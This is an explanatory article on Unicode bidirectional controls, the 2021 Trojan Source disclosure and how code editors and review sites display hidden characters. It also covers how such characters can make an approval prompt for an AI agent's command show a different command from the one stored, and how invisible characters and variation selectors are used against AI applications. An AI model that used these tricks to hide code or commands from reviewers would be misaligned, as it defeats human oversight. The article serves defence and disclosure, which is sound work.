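# Bidirectional text controls and the human review of AI outputs

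## Why can the same text look different to a person and to a machine?

Bidirectional text controls are invisible characters that tell software which direction to display a stretch of text. They are part of Unicode, the standard most computers use to represent writing, and people who write Arabic, Hebrew and other right-to-left scripts sometimes need them to make a sentence legible. The controls change the order of the characters on the screen but not in the file, so a person reading the screen and a program reading the file can read different texts. *Trojan Source*, disclosed in 2021 by the security researchers Boucher and Anderson, showed that this difference can hide the real logic of source code from the people who review it. The difference matters just as much when a person has to approve text, code or a command that an AI system has produced.

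### Stored order and displayed order

A computer stores text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns each character its own number, called a code point, which people write in base sixteen after the prefix "U+". The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Hebrew letter alef is U+05D0. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to *General Structure*, the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the standard's design. Version 18.0 brought the number of characters to 172,808, according to the Consortium's September 2026 release announcement.

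A code point identifies a character, while the font determines its shape and the software that draws the line determines its place on the screen. An Arabic letter, for instance, has one code point but takes a different shape at the start, in the middle and at the end of a word. A reader therefore always sees a rendering of the file's contents. This is easy to miss in English, because the letters appear from left to right in the order the file stores them.

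A file stores text in logical order, which roughly follows the order of typing and speech, while the screen shows it in display order. The first letter of a Hebrew word therefore comes first in the file but appears at the right-hand end of the word on the screen. Files could in principle store the display order instead, but programs that search text or parse numbers are built for letters in spelling order and digits with the largest unit first. The display order also depends on the width of the window. Software breaks a paragraph into lines before it reorders each line, so a wider window can put the same words in different places.

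### How the bidirectional algorithm orders a line

Arabic and Hebrew text rarely runs in one direction for long. The letters run from right to left, but numbers run from left to right, as do brand names and technical terms left in Latin letters. Without shared rules, two programs could display the same mixed line in different orders. The Unicode Consortium (2026) provides these rules in Unicode Standard Annex 9, which defines the bidirectional algorithm. Software that displays right-to-left characters must follow the algorithm to conform to the standard.

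The algorithm splits the text into paragraphs and gives each one a direction. By default, it uses the direction of the paragraph's first "strong" character, meaning one with a fixed direction of its own. Strong characters include Latin, Greek, Cyrillic and Chinese characters, which run left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic letters, which run right to left. A paragraph with no strong characters runs left to right. An application can also set the direction itself.

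Digits, plus signs, commas and currency symbols have only a "weak" direction, which depends on their neighbours. A comma between two digits counts as part of the number, but a comma followed by a space does not. When a Hebrew sentence lists several numbers, each number therefore reads from left to right, but the list runs from right to left. Spaces and most other punctuation are "neutral". They take the direction of the text around them if both sides agree, and otherwise the direction of the passage that contains them. Brackets are treated specially so that both halves of a pair have the same direction.

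The algorithm uses all this to assign every character an embedding level, which is how deeply the character is nested within changes of direction. Text at even levels runs left to right, and text at odd levels runs right to left. In an English paragraph, the English letters have level 0, the letters of a Hebrew phrase have level 1, and the digits of a number within that phrase usually have level 2. Writers can create deeper levels with bidi controls, up to 125.

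The algorithm then uses the levels to reorder each line. Starting from the highest level on the line and going down to the lowest odd one, it reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. The Unicode Consortium illustrates this with capital letters standing for Hebrew or Arabic ones. In the stored line "car means CAR.", the three capitals have level 1, and reversing them gives "car means RAC.", the order a reader of a right-to-left script expects. In a second example, the whole of "car MEANS CAR." is marked as right-to-left text, so the English word has level 2 and the rest has level 1. The first pass reverses only the English word, giving "rac MEANS CAR.", and the second reverses everything, giving ".RAC SNAEM car". Because "car" was reversed twice, it is legible again, and it now appears at the right-hand end, where a right-to-left reader begins.

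Brackets also change shape in right-to-left text, so a reader cannot tell from a bracket's shape on the screen which code point the file contains. U+0028 is officially named "left parenthesis", but it means "opening parenthesis", and an opening parenthesis has to face the other way in right-to-left text. The algorithm therefore shows it as ")" wherever it has an odd level. The less-than and greater-than signs behave the same way.

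The rules apply to ordinary sentences such as "Say שלום!", which contains the Hebrew word *shalom* ("peace"), spelled shin, lamed, vav, mem.

| Position from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical order | S | a | y | space | shin | lamed | vav | mem | ! |
| Embedding level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Display order | S | a | y | space | mem | vav | lamed | shin | ! |

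The line contains no bidi control and displays correctly, but its characters are stored in one order and shown in another. Millions of such lines are sent over the internet every day without harming anyone.

### The bidi controls

The exclamation mark in that line is in the right place if it belongs to the English sentence, but if it belongs to the Hebrew word, a Hebrew reader expects it on the left, after the last letter. The automatic rules cannot determine which the writer meant, so Unicode has twelve bidi controls for such cases. Davis, Leroy and colleagues (2022) stress in *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing*, a proposal by Unicode specialists, that controls of this kind have been in the standard since its first version in 1991 and that plain text needs them to display properly.

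| Kind | Name | Code point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Left-to-right embedding | U+202A | Treats the following text as a left-to-right passage |
| Embedding | Right-to-left embedding | U+202B | Treats the following text as a right-to-left passage |
| Override | Left-to-right override | U+202D | Forces all following characters to run left to right |
| Override | Right-to-left override | U+202E | Forces all following characters to run right to left |
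| Closing character | Pop directional formatting | U+202C | Ends the last open embedding or override |
| Isolate | Left-to-right isolate | U+2066 | Sets a left-to-right passage apart from its surroundings |
| Isolate | Right-to-left isolate | U+2067 | Sets a right-to-left passage apart from its surroundings |
| Isolate | First strong isolate | U+2068 | Sets a passage apart and takes its direction from its first strong character |
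| Closing character | Pop directional isolate | U+2069 | Ends the last open isolate, and any embedding or override still open within it |
| Directional mark | Left-to-right mark | U+200E | Acts like an invisible left-to-right letter |
| Directional mark | Right-to-left mark | U+200F | Acts like an invisible Hebrew letter |
| Directional mark | Arabic letter mark | U+061C | Acts like an invisible Arabic letter |

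A directional mark is the mildest fix. With a right-to-left mark directly after it, the exclamation mark would sit between two right-to-left characters, and the algorithm would display it to the left of the Hebrew word. Embeddings, overrides and isolates are stronger because they affect all the text up to their closing character.

An override replaces the characters' own direction. Under a right-to-left override, the algorithm treats Latin letters and digits as right-to-left characters and displays them in reverse order. Overrides have a few legitimate uses, such as in part numbers that mix letters of two scripts, but the Unicode Consortium advises writers to avoid them wherever possible for security reasons.

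An isolate sets the direction of the passage but lets each letter keep its own direction. It also prevents the text inside and the text outside from affecting each other's order, which an embedding does not do. The annex gives the example of an English sentence that names a Hebrew book title and then its price. The price correctly appears after the title if the title is in an isolate, but it appears before the title if the title is in an embedding, because the algorithm attaches the number to the right-to-left text that precedes it. Unicode added isolates in version 6.3 for this reason, and kept the older controls so that existing documents would display as before.

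The letters a, b and c are enough to show the difference between an override and an isolate. "Escaping" in the last row means the software shows each invisible character as visible text, here its code point in square brackets, instead of carrying out its instruction.

| | Right-to-left override | Right-to-left isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Logical order | U+202E, a, b, c, U+202C | U+2067, a, b, c, U+2069 |
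| Display order | c b a | a b c |
| With the controls escaped | [U+202E] a b c [U+202C] | [U+2067] a b c [U+2069] |

In the first column, the override turns the three letters into right-to-left characters at level 1, so the algorithm reverses them once and produces "c b a". In the second, the letters remain left-to-right characters within a right-to-left passage. They get level 2, so the algorithm reverses them twice, which restores their original order. Boucher and Anderson give "c b a" as the result of a similar example with an isolate, but the annex's rules do not produce that result for Latin letters. Isolates can still rearrange a line by changing the order of punctuation and whole passages.

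A person who sees only the second row cannot tell that either line contains a control. The line with the isolate does not even have an odd order that might arouse suspicion.

The algorithm handles each paragraph separately and closes any control still open at its end, so a control without its closing character cannot affect the next paragraph. What counts as a paragraph depends partly on the software. Unicode allows tools to treat the end of a line as the end of a paragraph, and Viktorin (2021), in *Unicode-related Security Considerations for Python*, observes that most code editors and terminals do so. In source code, the reordering therefore usually stays within a single line. In running prose, a paragraph can be long, and a program that deletes one closing character by accident may disrupt the display of much of it.

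### What compilers and language models take in

Bidirectional controls concern only how text is displayed. The Unicode Consortium states that software should interpret characters in logical order and that the controls should not affect how a program parses or compares text. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a machine, displays nothing, so it has no reason to run the bidirectional algorithm and reads the characters in the order they appear in the file. Boucher and Anderson explain that most programming languages reject stray controls among their commands but accept them inside comments, which the compiler skips, and inside strings, which the program handles as data.

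Programs do not always follow the annex's recommendation to ignore the controls. Viktorin describes a line of Python in which invisible directional marks count towards a string's length, so a string of 100 visible letters is 200 characters long. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), the Unicode Consortium's standard for makers of programming languages and editors, warns of accidental errors, which need no attacker, wherever a compiler and a reader interpret the same line differently.

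Like compilers, language models work from the stored text, not the displayed text. Software splits this text into short pieces, called tokens, and passes them to the model as numbers. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand source code, relies on the difference between the rendered order a person sees and the stored string the model receives. However, software may remove or replace unusual characters before the text reaches the model, and systems may vary in how they treat them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weak points in systems built around language models, therefore recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and raising an alert whenever control characters have disappeared.

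The same split occurs in the other direction, when a model produces text and a person reads it. The model outputs a stored sequence, and the person sees it as the display software renders it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of AI coding agents, notes that an operator responding to an approval prompt may therefore authorise a command other than the one on the screen.

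### Other invisible characters and homoglyphs

Bidi controls are one of several reasons why text on the screen may differ from the text in the file. People often discuss them with two others, but a defence against one of the three does little against the other two.

Many other invisible characters leave the order of the text unchanged. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two letters from joining. Because these characters are in the file but cannot be seen, a machine may treat two words that look identical as different. For *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), researchers took the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters and displayed each in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. They excluded those that produced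 a visible sign or, like the right-to-left override, altered the layout, which left 130 invisible characters. The researchers caution that invisibility depends on the setting, since a left-to-right override, for example, may change nothing in English text and become noticeable only among right-to-left letters.

That count excludes variation selectors because Unicode classifies them under a different category. These are invisible characters that choose between alternative forms of the character before them. With version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium began recommending that software make irregular uses of them visible, since research has shown that sequences of variation selectors can be used to attack AI applications.

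Homoglyphs are visible characters that look the same but have different code points, such as the Latin o (U+006F), the Cyrillic о (U+043E) and the Greek omicron (U+03BF). Unicode encodes these three separately because they belong to different scripts and because many older character sets already distinguished them. As the Unicode Consortium notes in its guidance on identifiers, a machine can easily tell them apart because it compares numbers, but a person comparing shapes may be unable to. The characters appear in the same order on the screen as in the file, and only their identity is in doubt.

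A search for the twelve bidi controls will therefore miss a zero-width space or a Cyrillic letter in an English word. It will also miss some cases of misleading order, because the ordinary rules of the algorithm can make a Hebrew variable name and the number after it swap places on the screen, even in a line that contains no controls. Davis and colleagues point out that many reports on the subject overlooked this.

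## What did the Trojan Source disclosures show?

Criminals were disguising files with direction overrides at least ten years before *Trojan Source*, and a programmer reported a similar trick in source code in 2017. In November 2021, Boucher and Anderson showed that the problem was general by building deceptive programs in eight programming languages, and later in four more. They searched public code for earlier attacks and gave the makers of vulnerable software 99 days to prepare before publishing.

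### Overrides before 2021

Early attackers targeted people who open email attachments. KrebsOnSecurity (2011), a security news site, reported that spammers were putting right-to-left overrides in the names of attached files. Windows uses the end of the stored name to determine a file's type, and it runs a file ending in ".exe" as a program. The override reversed the end of the name on the screen, so the program looked like a Word document ending in ".doc". One such file downloaded the Bredolab malware. According to the security firm Commtouch, large waves of malware spam came every 10 to 14 days in 2010, but by September 2011 they sometimes came three times a day, and many used the override.

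Brian Krebs, who runs the site, renamed a copy of the Windows command prompt to disguise it and tried to attach it to a Gmail message. Gmail recognised the file as a program and blocked it, but the warning included the file's name, and the override in that name reversed part of the text. Software can therefore read a stored name correctly and still show a person a garbled warning.

Attackers could disguise other names in the same way. *E-mail address spoofing with RLO* (2011) explained how an override can make the address in a reply's "To" field look like a different one. Boucher and Anderson mention at least one family of malware that used bidi controls to disguise the names of malicious system services.

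The disguised attachments used overrides to mislead people, but spammers also used them to evade filters. They stored words backwards and used the override to display them in the correct order, so recipients could read the message but a filter that searched the stored text for suspicious words could not find them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Strange phishing/spam e-mails* describes messages of this kind, and Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014) reported a later case.

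In May 2017, a programmer with the username karalabe (2017) reported a source-code version to the developers of the programming language Go, under the title *proposal: spec: disallow LTR/RTL characters in string literals?* The report contained a line that appeared to set a number to 1. The compiled program set it to 0, because some characters that seemed to follow a string were actually inside it. The programmer warned that a similar line could change a file's permissions, and that nobody would inspect code that looked so ordinary. The report proposed requiring programmers to write bidirectional control characters in escaped form.

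Go's maintainers agreed that the problem was real but preferred a check in a separate tool to a change in the language. In October 2017 they put the proposal on hold until someone listed what the tool should look for. The proposal was still open when *Trojan Source* came out four years later. Boucher and Anderson found the report only after publishing, and they acknowledge that it describes something close to one of their techniques. Their work was new in its breadth, covering many languages, several kinds of deception and the tools that programmers use to read code.

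### How a comment can pass for code

A compiler recognises a comment or a string by the characters that mark its start and end, such as a pair of slashes or a quotation mark. Most compilers accept almost any character in between, including bidi controls.

The bidirectional algorithm ignores string boundaries. It treats a quotation mark as ordinary punctuation and reorders it with the surrounding text. A control character inside a string can therefore make the closing quotation mark, or the code after it, appear elsewhere on the line, so that the reviewer sees the string end at a different point from where the compiler ends it.

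Boucher and Anderson's main insight was that an attacker can arrange the controls so that the displayed line is also valid code, but with a different meaning. They compare the result to an anagram, in which the characters of one program spell out another. Moving characters at random would produce gibberish that any reviewer would question. Isolates make the attacker's arrangement easier, because the algorithm moves an isolate as a single block and a writer can nest isolates.

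"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" describes three classes of deception and does not claim that the list is complete. In one class, the early return, a command to leave a function looks like part of a comment or string, so the function stops there and the code below it never runs. In the paper's example, a function appears to take money out of a bank account but leaves the balance unchanged.

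In a commenting-out attack, a line that seems to be active code is inside a comment. A reviewer might, for instance, see a check that the user is an administrator, but the program never runs it. In a stretched-string attack, text that seems to follow a string is part of it, so two strings that look identical on the screen are different and a comparison between them fails.

The threat model assumes an attacker with modest capabilities. The attacker can propose a change to the target program or to a component it uses, or post a code sample online and wait for the target's developers to copy it. Copied code can still carry the attack because bidi controls survive copy and paste in most browsers, editors and operating systems.

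The compiler translates the stored code correctly, so the attacker does not have to tamper with it. The attacker does have to get past human review, which large open-source projects depend on because they accept changes from strangers. Boucher and Anderson recall an attempt in 2003 to plant a backdoor in an operating-system kernel by changing a double equals sign to a single one. Experienced developers saw the change and stopped it. A Trojan Source attack is meant to hide such changes from reviewers.

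### Tests in twelve languages

In the standard test, Boucher and Anderson ran a small program whose displayed code should print nothing, and it printed "You are an admin." Their 2021 announcement covered C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The version they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023 added SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity.

All three classes worked in all twelve languages. In some cases, though, the displayed code followed the language's rules but didn't look like code programmers normally write.

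| Languages | Early return | Commented-out code | Stretched string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL | Normal style | Normal style | Normal style |
| C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Rust, Go, Bash | Unusual style | Normal style | Normal style |
| Assembly, Solidity | Normal style | Normal style | Unusual style |

The difference matters because a reviewer can notice unusual style. In C, reversing the characters that close a comment (`*/`) produces the ones that open it (`/*`), so an early return leaves an odd-looking comment marker on the screen.

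The researchers tested only one or two tools for each language. The Bash result comes from zsh, a related program, and the SQL result from the database SQLite. They got the same results when they repeated the experiments with a Chinese and an Israeli text-encoding standard. Boucher and Anderson conclude that any standard that lets writers control the display order is likely to have the same weakness.

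Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, was the only one whose compiler already had a partial defence. The compiler rejected code containing the older controls, embeddings and overrides, but accepted isolates, so the attack still worked. C#, unusually, accepted bidi controls even within variable names, and treated a name with a control as identical to the same name without one.

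Boucher and Anderson also tried two methods that don't reorder the text. The first used homoglyphs to give two different functions names that looked the same, so a programmer could call a harmful function while appearing to call a familiar one. This worked in all of the twelve languages except assembly and Solidity. However, GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, reported an error, and the Rust compiler issued a warning about confusable letters.

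The second method put an invisible character in a function's name. It mostly failed because nearly all the compilers rejected the name, although Apple's C compiler only gave a warning, and SQL and zsh accepted it. After the disclosure, open-source contributors pointed out that invisible characters can also prevent a compiler from recognising the end of a comment. The code that follows then looks active but never runs. This has the same effect as commented-out code without any bidi control.

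### No test with human reviewers

Boucher and Anderson showed that the displayed program can differ from the stored one, and they checked which common editors and code-hosting sites displayed the misleading version. Their experiments had no human reviewers and so did not measure how many programmers would miss the problem.

Boucher and Anderson's statements about how developers would react are predictions. Many editors show comments in a different colour from code, and in some of the tests the colours looked wrong. They expect that most developers would not notice this, or would not investigate far enough to find the cause. They also suspect that few would pay attention to a cursor that jumps as it moves along the line.

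A reader of KrebsOnSecurity (2021) disagreed in a comment on the site's report of the disclosure. This reader had opened the published examples in the editor Visual Studio Code and found that the colours clearly showed which parts were comments. Another reader replied that many people review changes on a website and never open them in an editor. An experiment would have to vary where reviewers view the code. The exchange cannot replace that experiment, because the first reader already knew that the files contained a trick.

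The test programs were also short and simple. A reviewer of a real change may have hundreds of lines to read, which could make an oddity easier to miss. But real projects run automatic tests, which might reveal that a program does not behave as its code suggests. Boucher and Anderson assume that an attacker would choose a change subtle enough to pass those tests. For ethical reasons, they did not try the attack on other people's projects. Their work shows that the deception is possible but does not estimate how often it would succeed.

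### Searches for real attacks

To find out whether anyone was already using the technique, Boucher and Anderson wrote a search pattern for unterminated controls in comments and strings. The code-hosting site GitHub ran it on the public commits (recorded sets of changes to a project's files) it had received from January to mid-October 2021.

The search covered more than a billion commits and matched 7,444, or fewer than one in 130,000. These led to 2,096 different files that were still public in October 2021. False positives made up 98.8% of the results. Some were badly formed strings in languages written from right to left. Others had a stray control at the start of a file path or in a template for translated text. Boucher and Anderson suspect that programming tools had inserted most of these controls by mistake.

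The remaining 1.2%, about 25 files if the percentage refers to files, used bidi controls in ways that resembled the attack. One result came from Slither, a security checker for Solidity code that already searched for right-to-left overrides. Its example of the danger was an override that made two variables appear to swap places. Other files contained JavaScript deliberately made hard to read with bidi controls, which is not necessarily malicious. Several were tools for disguising file names, as in the email attacks.

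Two more results came from organisations that had received Boucher and Anderson's confidential warning and were experimenting with the technique in public before the agreed disclosure date. The researchers describe no case of someone using it to hide harmful code in another project.

The developers of Rust separately searched crates.io, the public library from which Rust programmers download packages, called crates. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) reports that they examined every version of every crate published up to 17 October 2021. Only five crates contained any of the nine embedding, override, isolate and closing characters, and none of the uses was malicious. In the GNU mailing list discussion *Unicode confusables and reordering characters considered harmful*, Heytings (2021) puts the total at 70,322 crates, so about one in 14,000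 contained any of these characters.

The Rust search covered the library's whole history and counted every use of the nine characters, whether or not the control had a closing character. The GitHub search covered far more code, but less than ten months of it, and counted only controls without a closing character. Together, the searches make it unlikely that attackers were using the technique widely in public code in 2021. Neither covered private code, and both ended before the public announcement. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told KrebsOnSecurity on the day of the disclosure that the researchers had found no sign of attacks, but that people who now knew about the method might start using it.

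Criminals have continued to disguise file names. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) described a phishing message whose attachment looked like a PDF document but was a saved email. The reader who reported it said that Microsoft's email service had let it through with all its detection features on. A competing service, Mimecast, had recognised the override and renamed the file. In *Right to left override attacks are relics no more* (updated January 2026), Gellin also writes that such attacks are back. Gellin's employer, Hoxhunt, sells training against phishing and so has an interest in the subject.

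Both of these later reports concern the right-to-left override in email attacks. They are evidence that the old trick still works on people and some filters, but not that anyone has deceived a code reviewer with it. They also provide no evidence about attacks that use zero-width spaces or other invisible characters.

### The disclosure

The idea dates from 26 June 2021 and grew out of the researchers' earlier work on using the same kinds of characters to mislead language-processing systems. Boucher's *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed. Between 25 July and 4 August, he and Anderson sent a two-page summary to 13 companies and open-source organisations and asked them to keep it confidential until 1 November, which gave the first recipients 99 days to prepare.

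The number of organisations eventually rose to 19. All of them confirmed receiving the report, and nine committed to releasing a patch. By Boucher's count, the 19 include those that joined through CERT/CC, a US government-backed centre that helps researchers warn many companies at once. The conference paper instead counts three more organisations beyond the 19.

Many first responses were discouraging. Seven of the 19 organisations used an outside company to receive reports of security problems. These companies often replied within hours but closed many of the reports as harmless, because they work from lists of familiar weaknesses that did not include this one. Boucher found that it helped to ask for a review by one of the organisation's own full-time employees. When a report stalled at an organisation that ran its own reporting system, he and Anderson could usually get it moving by messaging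 someone they already knew there.

Eleven organisations offered bug bounties, which are payments for reports of security problems. Five paid amounts ranging from $525 to $5,000, for a total of $11,232. Two of them had initially refused. Commercial firms were more likely to pay than non-profit projects, although a sample of 19 is too small to establish much.

On 18 October, the researchers obtained two CVE numbers, the security industry's standard labels for particular weaknesses. CVE-2021-42574 covers the reordering attack and CVE-2021-42694 the homoglyph variant. Software makers often issue these numbers for their own products, but none of the recipients wanted to issue one for a problem that affected everyone. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, issued both on the day of the request. Boucher remarks that MITRE does not seem to judge whether a reported weakness is real. Recipients still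 paid more attention once the reports had numbers.

The Unicode Consortium objected to the CVE entries' description of the Unicode specification as the source of the problem. The official entry, as reproduced in Alpine Linux's *CVE-2021-42574*, attributes the issue to the bidirectional algorithm but adds the Consortium's view that the issue lies in the nature of international text and can affect any application that supports it. The Consortium's note, as reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, adds that the algorithm already allows applications to adjust the display of program text so that it does not mislead. The two descriptions agree on what happens but differ on whether the standard is faulty or applications have failed to use an option it provides.

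Rust's developers were among the most cooperative recipients. They received the report on 25 July, learned the publication date in mid-September, searched their package library in October and released a compiler with a defence on 1 November. GitHub, two other code-hosting sites and several editors also added protections. Oracle's Java team, however, closed the report as "Not a Bug". The developers of Julia, a language for scientific computing, had not received the confidential report but added a defence after it became public.

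Boucher and Anderson conclude that a report about an unfamiliar kind of weakness is more likely to succeed if it names the recipient's own product and the harm that could follow. They also found that a shared message board, which CERT/CC provided from September, saved them from repeatedly answering the same questions, which had been a full-time job for several weeks.

Open-source projects need a different approach because some have no confidential way to receive reports. GCC was one of them. Commercial Linux companies such as Red Hat employ many of the people who maintain such projects, and these employees can prepare a patch in private. The researchers also used a closed mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, and this deadline encouraged the teams to have their patches ready.

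The most serious criticism in *Talking Trojan* (2022), a separate paper about the disclosure, and in Boucher's thesis is of how companies pay for reports. Companies typically pay no bounty for reports made through CERT/CC, and their own programmes often forbid researchers to tell others while the company fixes the problem. Researchers who want to be paid therefore have a reason to report to paying companies first. When many products share a weakness, this leaves non-paying organisations with less time to prepare. Boucher proposes that companies also pay for coordinated reports.

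The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected the Trojan Source paper five days after the public release. One reason the reviewers gave was that the publicity had broken the anonymity of the review, although one of the conference's chairs had confirmed that the release date should not interfere with the process. Boucher argues that reviewers should avoid looking up who wrote a paper, since a security warning is useful only if people hear about it.

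Companies did much less in response to the researchers' earlier warning to them that bidi controls, other invisible characters and homoglyphs could disrupt machine translation and hide abusive text from filters. More than two years later, Boucher found that almost nothing had changed. The one exception he names is Google Translate, which had become resistant to homoglyphs and other invisible characters but was still vulnerable to bidi controls. He suggests several reasons, including the cost of retraining a large model and disagreement within companies over whether the security team or the machine-learning team should fix the problem.

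## What do reviewers see in code editors and on code-review sites?

A reordering attack can deceive a reviewer only if the reviewer's software applies the hidden controls without showing them. Boucher and Anderson report that Oracle's Java team considered the attack a problem for code editors, not for the language. In the researchers' October 2021 test, six of ten editors and all three code-hosting sites displayed the misleading version of the code on at least one operating system. The three sites and Visual Studio Code have since started marking bidi controls by default, but some of the marks are easy to misread. In a separate test in December 2023, none of the three sites flagged homoglyphs.

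### The test of October 2021

Boucher and Anderson opened their example programs in ten editors and on the code-hosting sites GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab. They used Windows 10, macOS Big Sur and Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux. In the table, "misleading" means the program looked the way an attacker would want, and a dash means the test did not apply to that system.

| Tool | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
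|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code, Atom | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |
| Eclipse | Mangled | Misleading | Misleading |
| Visual Studio | Mangled | Misleading | – |
| Xcode | – | Misleading | – |
| Emacs | Misleading | Underscores | Misleading |
| Vim | Mangled | Code point | Code point |
| IntelliJ IDEA | Control character visible | Control character visible | Control character visible |
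| Notepad++ | Control symbol visible | – | – |
| Sublime Text | Controls had no effect | Controls had no effect | Controls had no effect |
| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | Misleading | Misleading, except in Safari | Misleading |

In every browser tested except Safari, all three sites showed the misleading version that the attack was meant to produce. In Safari, all three showed the characters in a different wrong order. The result depended on the browser, not the site, which suggests that the sites passed on the stored text and the browser arranged it.

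The editors varied more. The misleading version appeared in three of nine editors on Windows, five of nine on macOS and four of seven on Ubuntu. Eclipse, Visual Studio, Vim and Emacs each behaved differently depending on the operating system. Boucher and Anderson describe Vim as showing code points by default instead of reordering the text, yet on Windows it mangled the line. Two colleagues using the same editor on different operating systems could therefore see the same change differently.

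A mangled line gives the reviewer a reason to look more closely, though it is an accident and not a defence. Sublime Text did not act on the controls, so a reviewer would have read the code in the order the compiler reads it. The researchers do not record whether the editor showed any sign of the controls.

On macOS and Ubuntu, every tool in the test displayed the homoglyph, a look-alike letter, convincingly. On Windows, all did except Eclipse, which had no shape for the letter, and Vim, which displayed it incorrectly.

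### What the review sites show now

Programmers usually review a change as a pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request. The site displays a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. Other programmers read the diff before someone merges the change into the project.

In October 2021, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* announced a banner for files containing such text. In 2024, GitHub was warning that the text "may be interpreted or compiled differently than what appears below". GitHub advises reviewers to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary and do not disguise anything. Anyone who used the characters deliberately and correctly can ignore the warning.

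The announcement does not mention diffs, but others have found that GitHub shows more than a banner. *Exposing Trojan Source exploits in Emacs* (Corbet, 2021) reports that GitHub also marked the lines that contained overrides. *Unicode tricks in pull requests* (Müller, 2023) describes tests of pull requests on all three sites. On GitHub, Müller found an explanation of the attack and a button that switches between the two versions of the code. Müller's employer makes a competing review tool, so it benefits if the sites' own tools look weak, but the test files are public and anyone can repeat the test.

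GitHub's warning depends on JavaScript, the code that a web page runs in the reader's browser. One reader of Corbet's article, who refuses to run GitHub's JavaScript, opened an affected page and saw no warning.

In May 2025, GitHub announced a wider warning for files with "hidden Unicode text". It said that hidden characters can cause code to be read differently from how it appears, "especially by AI". GitHub did not list the characters that trigger the warning, but its description does not cover homoglyphs, which are visible.

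GitLab released its fix on 28 October 2021, a few days before the public disclosure. George (2021) explains in *GitLab Security Release* that someone could add malicious code to every earlier version without a reviewer noticing it in a merge request or the source viewer, which displays whole files. GitLab rated the problem medium severity. Its software now has the message "Potentially unwanted character detected: Unicode BiDi Control" for each bidi control, according to *Class: Gitlab::Unicode*, a reference page for GitLab's code.

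In Müller's test, GitLab added a single special character to the line and left the code in its misleading order. An explanation appeared only when the reviewer moved the mouse over that character. Müller points out that a reviewer who didn't hover over it might think the font was missing a letter.

Atlassian, the company behind Bitbucket, rated the same problem as high in severity. According to its *Multiple Products Security Advisory* (2021), the fix highlights bidi controls in the common places where its products display code, including pull requests. Organisations that run Bitbucket on their own servers had to install a new version to get the fix. Atlassian said in September 2025 that hovering over a highlighted character brings up a warning that such characters could hide malicious code. Mobile apps and mobile web pages show the highlight but not the warning.

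Müller found that Bitbucket also replaced the control with its code point and displayed the rest of the line in the order a compiler would read it. This design, called escaping, leaves the reviewer less to work out than the other two do.

None of the three sites warned Müller about a Cyrillic letter in a variable name or about an invisible character that JavaScript accepts as a letter. Boucher and Anderson, however, write that GitLab marks potential homoglyphs (look-alike characters). GitLab's reference page fits Müller's result better, since it lists search patterns for bidi controls and unusual spaces but none for look-alike letters, though another part of GitLab's code could check for them. Müller ran the test before GitHub introduced its wider warning, so GitHub may now warn about invisible characters.

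Some smaller review tools go further. *Add warning for BIDI characters in page renders and in diffs*, by Thornton, Morgan and colleagues, added a warning to both views in Gitea, software that organisations can use to run their own code-hosting site. It also added a button that escapes the text, and detection of non-breaking spaces and accents stored as separate characters. In Review Board, another review tool, an alert covers bidi controls and zero-width spaces and gives examples of each danger, so that reviewers know what kind of trick to look for.

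GitHub, GitLab and Atlassian do not say that their warnings can block a merge. A project can block merges with a separate automatic check, as Müller recommends. The check in Docs.rs' *reject bidi.rs*, for example, examines only the lines that a change adds.

### Warnings about a file and marks at a character

A warning at the top of a file alerts reviewers before they read any code, even if the bidirectional control is hundreds of lines down in a passage they would have skimmed. But the warning does not show where the control is, and the control may be in an old line that the current change does not touch. A file of Hebrew translations might carry the warning for years, so its reviewers would see the same warning whether or not the latest change had added a control.

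A mark at the control character shows where it is, and a mark that includes the code point also shows which control it is. The reviewer can then judge whether it belongs there. An isolate around a Hebrew name in a comment is probably harmless, but an override beside the closing quotation mark of an English string needs an explanation. A reviewer can still miss the mark in a long diff if they don't read that line.

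A tool that only marks an override still shows the letters reversed, so the reviewer has to work out their stored order. Escaping the override makes the letters appear in that order. Reviewers can also check by pressing GitHub's button, since any line that changes needs a closer look.

A banner warning reviewers that a file contains bidirectional controls works best alongside marks that show where the controls are. GitHub originally advised reviewers to open the file in another editor, which helps them find the controls only if they follow the advice and the editor reveals those characters.

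### What the editors show now

Visual Studio Code, the editor that GitHub recommends, began to show bidi controls by default in *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021), although users can turn this off. A month later, *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) added default highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that people could mistake for ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation.

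The developers caution that the highlighting cannot catch every deception. It identifies look-alike characters by rules of thumb, and the result depends on the user's font and language settings. They recommend opening a stranger's code in Restricted Mode, which the editor uses for folders that the user has not marked as trusted. This mode highlights every character outside ASCII, which is thorough but would include every Hebrew letter in a file with Hebrew comments.

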